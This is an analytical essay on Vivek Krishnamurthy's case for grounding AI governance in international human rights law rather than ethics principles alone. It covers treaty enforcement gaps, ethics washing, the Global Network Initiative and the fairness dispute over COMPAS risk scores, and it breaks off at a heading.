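# Vivek Krishnamurthy's case for international human rights law over AI ethics principles

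## Ethics principles, human rights law and the dispute of 2018 to 2020

Vivek Krishnamurthy is a law professor at the University of Colorado. Since 2018 he has argued, mostly with co-authors, that international human rights law should guide the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), and that ethics principles alone are not enough. His main text on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018), a five-author report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society.

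AI ethics principles are non-binding statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, that companies, governments or professional bodies adopt for AI. International human rights law consists of the treaties, official interpretations and court decisions that set out what states owe individuals. Between 2018 and 2020, lawyers, campaigners and philosophers disputed which of these norms should govern the makers and users of AI, and who could enforce them.

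People can agree with an ethics principle and still have no independent way to enforce it. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning system to score loan applicants and has published a principle of fairness. A rejected applicant may fully agree with the principle but have nobody to complain to except the bank. A legal right against discrimination would give her a claim, if a court or regulator will hear it.

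### How ethics principles multiplied

Tachovsky and Goldman report in *Taking a Human Rights Approach to AI Governance*, written for the Rockefeller Foundation, that over 80 AI ethics frameworks appeared in five years. They took the figure from *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). The three ETH Zurich researchers searched the web and followed citations until 23 April 2019 and identified 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34. The search found none issued by an African or South American country, but it covered only five European languages and may have missed some.

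The ETH team then coded the texts by hand for the values in them. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No value appeared in all of them. The same value could also mean different things in different texts. "Transparency" could mean publishing source code, disclosing how a company uses data, or admitting a system's limitations. Some of the principles conflict. Developers who want to remove bias may need larger and more varied datasets, while respect for privacy means letting people withhold their data. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principle should give way in such a conflict and who should enforce any of them.

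The number covers documents of many kinds, including a report by a House of Lords committee and several annual reviews by a research institute. It also includes two of the best-known texts from the human rights side, the Toronto Declaration and Mark Latonero's report for Data & Society, so it cannot be used to count the people who chose ethics over rights. The categories have continued to overlap. Chatham House, the British policy institute, pointed out in 2023 that many statements presented as "AI ethics" include human rights law, and that UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI puts respect for human rights first among its values.

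Many organisations turned to ethics partly out of worry. Governments and companies were hearing that AI would destroy jobs, entrench bias and escape accountability, and they could respond quickly by appointing an expert committee or publishing a page of principles. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* adds that Europe, the United States and China were competing over the technology, and that general ethical guidance looked less likely than law to hold back industry. This commercial explanation is conjecture. The evidence that speed mattered is stronger, at least in Europe, where the European Commission's expert group on AI gave speed as its priority. The group did not intend its ethics guidelines to replace regulation, and it made separate recommendations on regulation in June 2019.

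### The legal instruments

Rights advocates in this dispute repeatedly cited the same few texts. The oldest is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a list of the rights every person has from birth, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. It is a resolution and does not bind states, but Canada and many others hold that the UN Charter, which is binding, obliges them to observe the rights in the Declaration.

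Two 1966 treaties turn the list of rights into obligations for the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers matters such as fair trial, takes full effect on ratification. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires gradual progress, as far as a state's resources allow. Both came into force in 1976.

The Covenants address states. For companies the central text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, which have three parts:

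- **Protect.** States must protect people against abuse of their rights by businesses.
- **Respect.** Companies should avoid causing or contributing to such harm. To that end they should carry out human rights due diligence, meaning continuing work to find, prevent and reduce the harm they do to people's rights.
- **Remedy.** People whose rights a business has harmed should be able to obtain something for it, such as compensation, correction or a court order. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors stress that this duty falls on the state above all, though companies should also make good the harm they do.

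The Guiding Principles are not themselves law, which matters a good deal in a field where companies build most of the technology.

### Krishnamurthy and his texts

Krishnamurthy came to AI from business and human rights, the legal specialism around the Guiding Principles. According to his CV, he worked at the law firm Foley Hoag from 2010 to 2014, partly in its business and human rights practice, and then at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, where students handle technology matters for real clients. In 2018 and 2019 he was counsel at Foley Hoag again and lectured at Harvard. During those years he also worked on a method for assessing how well the member companies of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance on privacy and free expression online, protect their users' rights. He moved to the University of Ottawa in 2019 and to Colorado in 2023, and has since advised on legislation in Canada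 and Colorado. His years of advising companies probably help explain why due diligence is so prominent in the 2018 report.

That report, dated 25 September 2018, examines six uses of AI: risk assessment in criminal justice, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, content moderation, hiring and essay marking. Krishnamurthy is the third of its five authors, and he puts his share of the work at 30% in his CV. The Canadian government sponsored the report, and Harvard Law School's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights* (2018) names the Digital Inclusion Lab at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, as the source of part of the money. The same lab had drafted a strategy paper on AI and human rights, which the five authors cite as one of two significant documents in the young field. They state that the views are theirs alone, though the sponsor needed little persuading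 to approach AI through human rights.

The report's first finding is that the existing dialogue on the ethics of AI "should expand to consider the human rights implications of these technologies." "Expand" is a modest verb, since it means that the people already discussing ethics would take on more but keep what they have in place.

In October 2018, Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso made their case to a wider audience in a post titled "It's not enough for AI to be 'ethical'; it must also be 'rights respecting'". The Berkman Klein Center's notice quotes the post's central claim that human rights deserves "pride of place among the navigational aids" for AI. The post goes further than the report because it ranks human rights first, though it still leaves room for other aids.

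The argument came up again in July 2019 on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Krishnamurthy appeared with David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Kaye's own UN report on AI dealt with expression, privacy and non-discrimination, according to EDRi's *UN Special Rapporteur analyses AI's impact on human rights* (2018). The episode summary in CSIS's *A Human Rights-based Approach to A.I.* describes ethics as "a critical framework" but not a replacement for human rights. Krishnamurthy's CV lists two book chapters from 2021, "AI and Human Rights Law" and "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: A Contested Relationship", with no co-author for either.

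### Others who made the case for rights

Others wanted human rights law at the centre before Krishnamurthy did, and some were more radical. Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights organisation, led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration. They presented it at the RightsCon conference on 16 May 2018, according to Access Now's launch statement (2018).

The Toronto Declaration deals with a single right, equality and freedom from discrimination. It calls on states to keep opaque "black box" systems out of high-risk settings, and on companies not to deploy any system whose risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to reduce. Under the Declaration, people harmed by a system must have a way to obtain a remedy, and that process should be in place before anyone deploys the system.

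The drafters were conciliatory about ethics, offering human rights law as a foundation on which others could build ethical frameworks. The explainer *Human rights and AI* on the declaration's website is blunter, calling ethical principles "not universal, measurable or enforceable" and human rights "ethics codified with law". This contrast is somewhat overstated. A declaration by campaigners is no more binding than a company's code of ethics, and its authority comes from the law it restates. The drafters call that law "universally binding", but the Covenants bind only the states that have ratified them.

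Access Now took a broader approach in November 2018 with *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Lindsey Andersen, surveyed most of the rights in the Universal Declaration and the Covenants, and added data protection from the European Union's charter of rights. She called for data protection laws, separate safeguards for government and private uses of AI, and more research. She also gave the clearest account of how ethics and rights might work together. A company adopts a principle against reinforcing social bias, the rights to privacy and non-discrimination make that principle more specific, and the human rights system can offer a remedy if the company breaks it. This account relies mostly on the last step, which depends on whether a person harmed by a company can actually get a hearing.

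In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written for the New York research institute Data & Society, Mark Latonero proposed human rights as a "North Star" for people developing AI. He recommended that companies assess their systems' effects on human rights throughout the systems' lives, and that they talk to local civil society groups where the dangers are greatest. He was also more willing than the others to admit limits. In his executive summary, he wrote that human rights cannot address every concern about AI, and that lawyers and engineers would have to work together to translate human rights principles, which were not written as technical specifications.

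A year later, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) took the strongest position against ethics principles in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, a paper from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung: "We must stop focusing the discourse on ethical principles." They wanted international pressure on states and companies that fail to protect people, and they wanted credit for leadership to go to those who develop legal obligations rather than those who issue more guidelines. Some of their evidence that rights standards are enforceable is weak. One of their examples is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 American abortion ruling, which rested on the US Constitution and was overturned by the Supreme Court in 2022.

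Even Saslow and Lorenz describe their proposal in their introduction as "adding to the ethics discourse" by anchoring it in human rights law, which is close to what the Toronto drafters had offered. They do not quite argue that rights should replace ethics, although a few sentences in their summary fit that stronger claim. Very little else in this group of texts does, and Krishnamurthy's use of "expand", "also" and "among" counts against attributing it to him.

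The agreement among these writers is less impressive than the number of publications suggests, because many of them knew one another's work at first hand. Latonero advised on the 2018 report. Access Now took part in a workshop on AI and human rights at Data & Society before either organisation published its report. Amy Lehr, who hosted the podcast, later wrote a book chapter with Krishnamurthy. After an October 2019 workshop meant to test the human rights approach, Tachovsky and Goldman, who were sympathetic to it, listed its advantages over ethical frameworks but admitted that there was "little clarity" about what it would look like in practice.

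### Ethics washing

Some critics thought companies used ethics principles for "ethics washing", which meant adopting them to look responsible or to put off regulation. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Ben Wagner (2018) credited the term to a talk by Chris Marsden in May 2018. Wagner himself wrote that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'".

Wagner gives two examples. At a conference, a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, the AI company, insisted that the company behaved ethically. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that. The second example is the European Commission's announcement that it would base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply enforce the Charter. He argues that by turning rights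 into ethical guidance, it produced "potential" rights that nobody could claim in court.

The second example, the Commission's plan, is stronger because it can be judged from its text, which restated legally binding norms in a form without legal force. The remark on a conference panel shows how one employee talked, but it is weak evidence of why dozens of organisations wrote principles. The complaint about enforcement also does not depend on bad motives, because a bank's principle of fairness, even if sincere, does not help an applicant the bank turns down.

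Wagner does not reject ethics, and his proposed cure applies to both camps. He lists six conditions that a serious commitment should meet, whether its authors speak of ethics or of rights. They should:

- involve outsiders early and regularly;
- provide for independent oversight from outside;
- make clear how and why they took their decisions;
- keep to a stable list of standards and justify the selection;
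- ensure that ethics does not substitute for fundamental or human rights;
- explain how the commitment relates to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

A company that declared its respect for human rights but allowed no outside scrutiny would fail this test, as would one that only published a statement of its values.

Later publications have repeated the charge. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* notes that, despite all the discussion of ethics and principles, compliance "often rests on voluntarism". Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), an angry polemic, claims that companies hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects, especially large language models. The UN body's complaint is more useful because it concerns arrangements that anyone can check.

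The best defence of ethics came from Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. She accepts that technology companies have used the word "ethics" to resist regulation, but objects to the "ethics bashing" that followed, in which critics equate moral philosophy with the ethics boards and self-governance schemes that companies set up in its name. Bietti sees ethics as a way of asking whether a practice is justified and how competing policies compare, which does not commit anyone to self-regulation. Someone who reasons ethically about a company's ethics board may well conclude that the board is a sham and that the state should legislate.

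Bietti's defence of ethical reasoning seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the cruder versions of the ethics-washing charge, since calling ethics washing wrong is itself an ethical judgement. The philosopher Cansu Canca also defended ethics against the rights camp, on the question of how to decide hard cases. But Bietti's argument gives much less support to the 84 documents in the ETH survey. A published list of values may be the product of careful inquiry or written quickly by a communications department, but either way a rejected loan applicant can't learn from it where to complain.

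## The argument and how far the law binds companies

The 2018 report contains an answer for the rejected loan applicant, though Raso and colleagues, Krishnamurthy among them, never set it out as a formal argument. Its parts appear in the summary, the introduction and a short section on what human rights are. Together they make four premises:

1. Human rights are a set of norms on which states have already agreed, with a shared language and institutions.
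2. They are legal commitments, and not preferences that a company can adopt or drop.
3. Companies build most AI, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights.
4. People who suffer harm to their rights must be able to obtain a remedy.

In the introduction, Krishnamurthy and his co-authors give their first premise, that a human rights perspective is valuable because it offers "an agreed set of norms" and "a shared language and global infrastructure" through which different groups can deal with one another. In the summary, they call international human rights law a "universally accepted framework". That is a bigger claim, since governments can agree on a text while many of the people they govern reject parts of it.

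Other advocates emphasise the contrast with ethics more. The head of Ranking Digital Rights, which promotes standards for how internet and telecommunications companies treat their users' rights, wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books that her team no longer uses the word "ethics" in its work. She finds no consensus behind it, and asks whether a patriarchal authoritarian state can be "ethical", a question on which people disagree. But governments and scholars disagree about rights as well. An essayist for the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, suspects that some lawyers favour human rights law because it seems to offer moral certainty, and cites the theorist Hoover's view that human rights are "inherently contested". The philosopher Cansu Canca thinks people agree on them only at a general level.

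A more modest version of the premise survives these objections. Two governments that disagree about privacy can at least argue about the same treaty article, with decades of interpretation behind it. Anna Su's *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* similarly treats human rights law as an authoritative source of definitions for disputed words such as "fairness" and "equality". The ETH survey found "fairness" in most ethics documents but found no body responsible for defining it.

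Krishnamurthy and his co-authors use a legal conception of human rights for the second premise, though they acknowledge philosophical and moral ones. They mean the "binding legal commitments" in the Universal Declaration and the two Covenants, as later treaties, courts and UN committees have developed them. The committees do this through General Comments, their published interpretations of a treaty.

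The third premise rests on the Guiding Principles, and the authors support it with history. Britain began to industrialise in the 18th century, but Parliament did not start to legislate on the consequences until the mid-19th. Cars were common decades before the first comprehensive safety laws of the 1960s. They argue that AI is the first transformative technology to mature after the UN had spelled out what companies should do about human rights, so its makers cannot claim ignorance as earlier inventors could. This is a good reason to expect more of AI companies, but it does not show that anyone can compel them to do more.

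The fourth premise, which the authors take from the Guiding Principles, is that "a right without a remedy is no right at all". Article 2 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a firmer basis, because it obliges each state that ratifies the Covenant to provide an effective remedy for violations.

### Expanding the ethics discussion or replacing it

These premises are enough to support the report's own conclusion, that the discussion of AI ethics "should expand" to include human rights. The authors object that human rights have been left out, and point to the French and Indian papers on national AI strategy, which are each more than 100 pages long, take an ethics-based approach and barely mention human rights. If the people writing such strategies have overlooked agreed norms that their own governments have signed, they should take those norms into account.

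Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso gave human rights "pride of place" in their 2018 post. Justifying that priority requires showing that ethics principles lack something that human rights law has, such as legal force. The three writers did not ask readers to choose between the two, and the Berkman Klein Center describes the post as being about the importance of considering both.

Replacing ethics with human rights law would require an even stronger argument, showing that ethical reasoning contributes nothing once the law is in place. Saslow and Lorenz come closest to this position when they ask people to stop focusing on ethical principles and "instead shift the debate to human rights". The head of Ranking Digital Rights stopped using the language of ethics, but only for her own programme, and she accepted that scholars and policymakers might find it useful.

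The best evidence for reading Krishnamurthy this way is in the 2018 report's abstract, where Raso and colleagues describe a movement to embed ethics in AI and then introduce their own project with "on the other hand". The phrase contrasts the two projects but falls well short of a call to abandon one of them. The end of the report also counts against replacement. AI will benefit some people at the expense of others, and Raso and colleagues concede that the human rights system does not yet offer enough guidance on who should gain and who should lose. They leave the question to national governments, which should respect rights but also follow their country's "particular values and public policy priorities". That requires an argument about those values, which will be partly ethical.

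Later advocates have mostly kept to the middle position, which treats human rights as the primary basis for AI governance but not the only one. Chatham House described human rights in 2023 as an "existing and flexible baseline" for AI governance. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* (2023) makes the practical argument that there are now so many principles, audits and standards that companies struggle to work out what they should do and individuals do not know what to expect.

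### The route from a treaty to a company

The case for ranking human rights above ethics depends mostly on the second premise, because legal force is what a company's code of ethics most clearly lacks. The premise is true of only some human rights instruments, and those bind only some states.

The argument is weakest for the Universal Declaration. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors include the Declaration among the "binding legal commitments" in their introduction, but later correctly describe it as a non-binding resolution. To reconcile the two statements, they rely on Canada's reading of the UN Charter, citing a January 1979 letter from the Canadian government's Legal Bureau. A government's opinion about its own obligations deserves some weight, but this one concerns states, not companies.

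The Covenants bind only the states that ratify them, and the two countries with the leading AI developers have each ratified only one. The United States ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, but has only signed the one on economic, social and cultural rights, in 1977. China ratified the economic and social Covenant in 2001, but has only signed the civil and political one. China therefore has no duty under the Covenants to protect privacy and free expression from its technology companies, and the United States has none to protect the right to work.

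Even a state that has ratified both has to pass the obligation on. Canada, which joined the two Covenants in 1976, shows how this works for the loan applicant:

- **Treaty.** The Covenants oblige Canada to respect and protect the rights in them.
- **Duty to protect.** Canada must therefore prevent companies in its jurisdiction from abusing those rights. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors add that a state keeps its obligations when it privatises a service.
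- **Statute.** The Canadian Human Rights Act of 1977 forbids banks and other federally regulated businesses to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex.
- **Hearing.** An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to a commission, which can send her case to a tribunal.

The bank's legal duty comes from the Act. A tribunal may read the Act in the light of the Covenants, but the applicant does not need to mention them, and without the Act the Covenants would not give her a claim against the bank.

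A country can also reach the same result without the treaty. The US Congress banned some kinds of discrimination in lending with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, eighteen years before the United States ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights. When the United States ratified it, it declared the Covenant's main articles "not self-executing", which means people cannot sue under them in American courts unless Congress passes a statute. An American who sues a lender for discrimination is enforcing a full legal right that Congress created.

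In General Comment 24, the UN committee that interprets the economic and social Covenant explains what states must do about harm by business, including through legislation. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors found that every example it gives of a violation linked to business amounted to a state's failure to regulate the market. They also describe a company whose AI system will displace large numbers of workers. The state has the duty to protect the right to work, and the company cannot easily tell from the law what, if anything, it should do.

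The authors write that people have come to see businesses as having "their own responsibilities under international law", citing the Guiding Principles in a footnote. On the next page, they say that the Guiding Principles do not have the force of law, and cite a chapter by Justine Nolan subtitled "Soft Law or Not Law?". Lawyers use "soft law" for standards that carry official authority but that no court can enforce as they stand. The authors' choice of words is more careful than their claim about international law, because they generally say that the state has a "duty" and the company a "responsibility".

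Lawyers who work on the question have not settled how far human rights law binds companies. In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Lottie Lane treats the position of businesses as part of a wider legal uncertainty about AI and human rights, and examines what AI initiatives can do to reduce it. If these initiatives do help, documents that some rights advocates dismiss as mere ethics may be filling gaps in human rights law.

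### Where a state has not legislated

If the applicant lives in a country with no law against discrimination in lending, her best legal complaint may be against her own government. Grabina (2023), in *International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence, and the Challenge for the Pondering State*, summarises an argument by Jose-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Ramona Vijeyarasa that states must refrain from violating rights and must also ensure that others do not harm the people in their jurisdiction. On this argument, a state that fails to regulate AI adequately may itself be in breach.

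The argument follows naturally from the duty to protect, and it gives campaigners grounds to press a government. It is less useful to the applicant. UN committees hear complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted the procedure. A finding in her favour might lead to a better law some years later, but it would not bind the bank.

The Guiding Principles apply to the bank whether or not her state has legislated. She can say that the bank has failed to meet a standard the UN has endorsed, and investors or journalists may take notice, but she cannot enforce that standard in court. If a right without a remedy is no right at all, as the paper's maxim holds, then she has no right against the bank, and the second premise fails exactly where the fourth does. It would be more accurate to soften the maxim and say that she has a right for which her state has failed to provide a remedy.

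The gap also matters for companies that operate across borders. Su argues that human rights law could help against regulatory arbitrage, which is moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. A common standard could lead governments to pass similar laws. Until they do, a company can still move to a country that has ratified the Covenants but done little to enforce them. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, still saw a need for a comprehensive framework under international law. Supporters of the human rights approach would have less reason to ask for one if existing instruments already bound AI companies.

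### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) makes it hard to draw a sharp line between human rights and ethics codes. Companies join it by choice, as they would adopt a code of ethics, but then commit to human rights standards. According to Krishnamurthy and his co-authors, it had eleven member companies in 2018, including some of the biggest in AI. The members promised to carry out human rights due diligence on the risks their products and operations posed to free expression and privacy. Independent assessors checked every two years whether they were keeping this and their other commitments.

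Krishnamurthy's CV lists him on GNI's board from 2016 to 2018 and again from 2022 to 2024, and between those terms he worked on its method for assessing companies. He therefore knows GNI unusually well and has some stake in its reputation.

GNI differs from an ethics code mainly in where its standard comes from. A company that publishes its own principle of fairness can decide what fairness means and revise the definition when it becomes inconvenient. A GNI member has much less room to redefine privacy or free expression, because states, courts and UN committees have been working out the content of those rights for decades. Like an ethics code, GNI is voluntary, since no treaty or statute obliges a company to join. GNI members are independently assessed, which most ethics codes don't provide for, but a code could add this, and Ben Wagner's conditions for a serious commitment would require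 it.

That advantage is real but limited, and it does not depend on the claim that human rights law binds companies. The members' commitment covers two rights, so it does not help a loan applicant who suspects racial discrimination. She also needs someone to decide her case, but assessors examine a company's conduct in general.

Krishnamurthy and his co-authors also rely rather heavily on GNI as evidence. They find it "heartening" that many of the biggest AI developers have systems that trigger due diligence at every appropriate stage of a technology's life, citing the commitment by GNI's members as their example. A promise to assess risks to two rights is weak evidence of what many companies actually do, although the regular assessments make it stronger than a promise alone.

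### Private schemes and public rules

The authors themselves give a reason not to rely on such arrangements. They cite Richard Locke's study of private initiatives to improve labour rights in global supply chains, in which he found that the effectiveness of private regulation depends heavily on the strength of public rule-making institutions. Locke also thought that voluntary initiatives are inherently unable to reconcile the conflicting interests of many parties, and so cannot bring about solutions that need all of them to act together.

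Krishnamurthy and his co-authors conclude that governments should create incentives for companies to carry out effective due diligence, and should help young companies develop their technology in a way that respects rights. Locke's evidence concerns labour standards, and AI may differ, partly because an inspector can spot a locked fire exit more easily than a biased model. Still, voluntary schemes seem unlikely to work better where outsiders find the harm harder to observe.

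If, as Locke found, private schemes work well only where public institutions are strong, then whether a scheme is built on rights or ethics may matter less than whether the country has an effective regulator. The authors do not draw this conclusion, which is awkward for their dispute with ethics. The 2018 report's example of a strong public rule is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had just come into force. It requires companies that process personal data automatically to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved." A European bank's applicants can insist on that information whether the bank frames its commitments in terms of ethics or human rights.

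Much of Krishnamurthy's later work concerns national law. His 2021 chapter "AI and Human Rights Law" appeared in Martin-Bariteau and Scassa's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*. The editors observe that there has been relatively little litigation or legislation specific to AI, in Canada or elsewhere, and ask how far existing law can apply. Each contributor begins with the main challenges in one area of law and ends with its gaps. Krishnamurthy's other 2021 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: A Contested Relationship", appeared in *Leading Legal Disruption*, a volume for practising lawyers.

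Krishnamurthy's April 2026 CV also lists a 2023 report, written with Melissa Liauw, on the shortcomings of Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and a forthcoming chapter called "Legislating the Duty to Act Responsibly". Both fit the view that a responsibility becomes a legal duty when a legislature makes it one. His works in progress include a paper titled "Why Do Corporations Respect International Human Rights Law?" That question is harder to answer because international courts cannot compel corporations to respect it.

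## Whether human rights law can settle hard cases

A court or company that fully accepts human rights law still has to work out what the law requires of a particular AI system. Often the system helps some people and harms others, or advances one right at the expense of another. Raso and colleagues offer a method for finding these effects, but it is more useful for describing hard cases than for deciding them.

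### Measuring the change AI makes

The method first establishes how a field already affects human rights without AI, including whether people there can get mistakes corrected, and then identifies what the AI system changes. Suppose a hospital misdiagnoses 5% of its patients and an AI tool cuts that to 4%. The tool has a positive effect on the right to health, even though the hospital still misdiagnoses many people. The authors argue that without the first step, both optimists and pessimists attribute to AI effects that come from the institution using it.

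YouTube later provided a practical test of this comparison. Gaumond and Régis (2023) recount in *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights* that the company replaced many of its human moderators with AI during the coronavirus pandemic, and the rate of wrongful removals doubled. It rehired some of the moderators a few months later. Without the human error rate as a baseline, nobody could have told whether the AI was doing worse.

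Krishnamurthy and his co-authors trace the effects of AI on rights to at least three sources. The first is training data, since a system trained on biased records will reproduce the bias or make it worse. The second is design, because people choose what the system optimises and which variables it uses. The third is the system's interaction with its surroundings, which can produce results that nobody foresaw. An assessment before launch can detect problems in the data and the design, but harmful interactions may go undetected even after the system is running.

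A human rights assessment has to examine how the technology works. Gaumond and Régis give the example of a consulting firm that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The firm examined Facebook's moderation policies but not how the news feed algorithm had affected the violence against the Rohingya.

The 2018 report applies the method to its six uses of AI, from criminal risk scores to essay marking. Its authors left out self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which others had studied more, and thought the law of armed conflict suited weapons better. They also left out artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any task as well as a person, because they wanted to cover only technology in use or close to it. The method is awkward to apply to a chatbot that people consult about both their health and their job applications, because no single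 field can serve as the baseline.

All six case studies are desk research. Companies treat the workings of their systems as trade secrets, so the authors inferred the likely effects from published sources. The authors also left privacy out of most of the analysis, reasoning that nearly every AI system harms it.

A more serious weakness is that the method measures improvement, while human rights law sets a minimum. Suppose judges detain Black defendants twice as often as white defendants in the same circumstances, and an algorithm reduces the ratio to one and a half. This would count as a gain for equality under the second step, but the Black defendants would still have a good claim of discrimination.

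### Risk scores in criminal courts

Criminal justice decisions had problems before AI. Judges get tired and some are prejudiced. In the 1920s, statisticians began looking for facts about parolees that predict reoffending. Later tools relied on questionnaires, and two officials could score the same person differently. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada noted that a tool developed on data from the majority may not be valid for minorities. Raso and colleagues could not say whether these older tools had helped or harmed defendants' liberty overall.

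Their best evidence in favour of AI was a 2017 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors. Kleinberg's team trained a model on past cases and estimated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release. The city could have detained 40% fewer people with no rise in crime, or cut crime by 25% while detaining the same number. Jails would also have held fewer Black and Hispanic people.

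"Crime" is a loose word here, because the model predicted failure to appear in court. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* describes failure to appear as the only legal basis for such decisions in the city's non-felony cases. The results are also estimates, since nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed a hearing if released.

The evidence against COMPAS came from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 analysis by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked whether 7,214 defendants were arrested again within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among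 those who reoffended, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

The 2018 report describes the 45% and 23% as people rated "high risk", but ProPublica also counted medium scores. When its reporters counted only high scores, the gap was wider, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

Defenders of COMPAS could point out that, in the same tables, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which produced a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%. This mistake affects the 63% and 59% figures but has little effect on the false positive rates of 45% and 23%,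 so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Both sides also counted arrests rather than offences. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a Black defendant is more likely to be rearrested than a white defendant who behaves the same way.

Krishnamurthy and his co-authors drew a mixed conclusion. Low-risk defendants would probably gain liberty, but defendants' right to a fair hearing would probably suffer because they cannot challenge a secret formula. On equality, the evidence from New York and Florida pointed in opposite directions, and they found it "hard to know" which would prevail. The answer is honest, but it doesn't help a court that must decide whether to use the tool.

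American courts have gone on using such tools. They have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, according to the article *Psychological AI*, and some of the New York researchers went on to help build a tool for that city. The evidence on accuracy has mostly moved in the tools' favour:

- One early study had found that lay people predicted reoffending as well as algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they tried.
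- Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who overruled a bail algorithm. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done.
- The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his finding that at least 32% of the judges decided inconsistently enough that machine predictions might help them.

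These studies strengthen the case for the tools on grounds of liberty and public safety, but the dispute over equality would remain even if everyone agreed on the accuracy figures.

### Two ideas of fairness

A hypothetical tool rates two groups of 100 defendants each. It flags 60 people in group A and 20 in group B as risky. In both groups, 70% of those flagged go on to reoffend, as do 20% of those not flagged.

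| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 42 | 14 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 18 | 6 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 8 | 16 |
| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 32 | 64 |
| Total who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Share of that total flagged | 36% | about 9% |

One idea of fairness is that a judge should be able to read a flag the same way whichever group the defendant belongs to, and the tool meets that standard. Another is that people who would not reoffend should be equally likely to be flagged whatever their group. The tool fails badly by this second standard, because their risk of being flagged is about four times higher in group A.

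The gap follows from the arithmetic. The share of harmless people whom the tool flags equals the share of the group it flags, multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong and divided by the share of the group who would not reoffend. That is 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.36, for group A and 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.09, for group B. Kleinberg and two co-authors proved in 2016 that a score cannot satisfy several such standards at once, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups that reoffend at the same rate. Raso and colleagues cite the result but do not say which standard human rights law favours.

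The court could narrow the gap by requiring a higher predicted risk before it flags anyone in group A. But then two defendants who posed the same risk would get different treatment because of their group.

Discrimination law has a term for each complaint. Kate Jones of Chatham House, whose 2023 paper defends the use of human rights law for AI, explains that direct discrimination means treating people differently on a prohibited ground such as race, while indirect discrimination means treating everyone the same in a way that disadvantages a protected group "without an objective justification". If A and B are racial groups, separate cutoffs look like direct discrimination, and a single cutoff looks like indirect discrimination unless the court can justify it.

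Jones thinks that established legal standards reduce the need for fresh debate about what "fairness" means. In this example, the same debate recurs as a dispute about what counts as an objective justification, and the tests she describes do not determine which of the two ideas should apply. She accepts that courts may have to pay more attention to statistics and adopt more standardised thresholds.

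Still, the law gives the defendant more than a published principle of fairness would. Whoever uses the tool has to justify disadvantaging group A. The defendant can also raise what Jones calls structural discrimination, by arguing that the group's higher reoffending rate partly reflects how the police treat its members.

### Canca's objection

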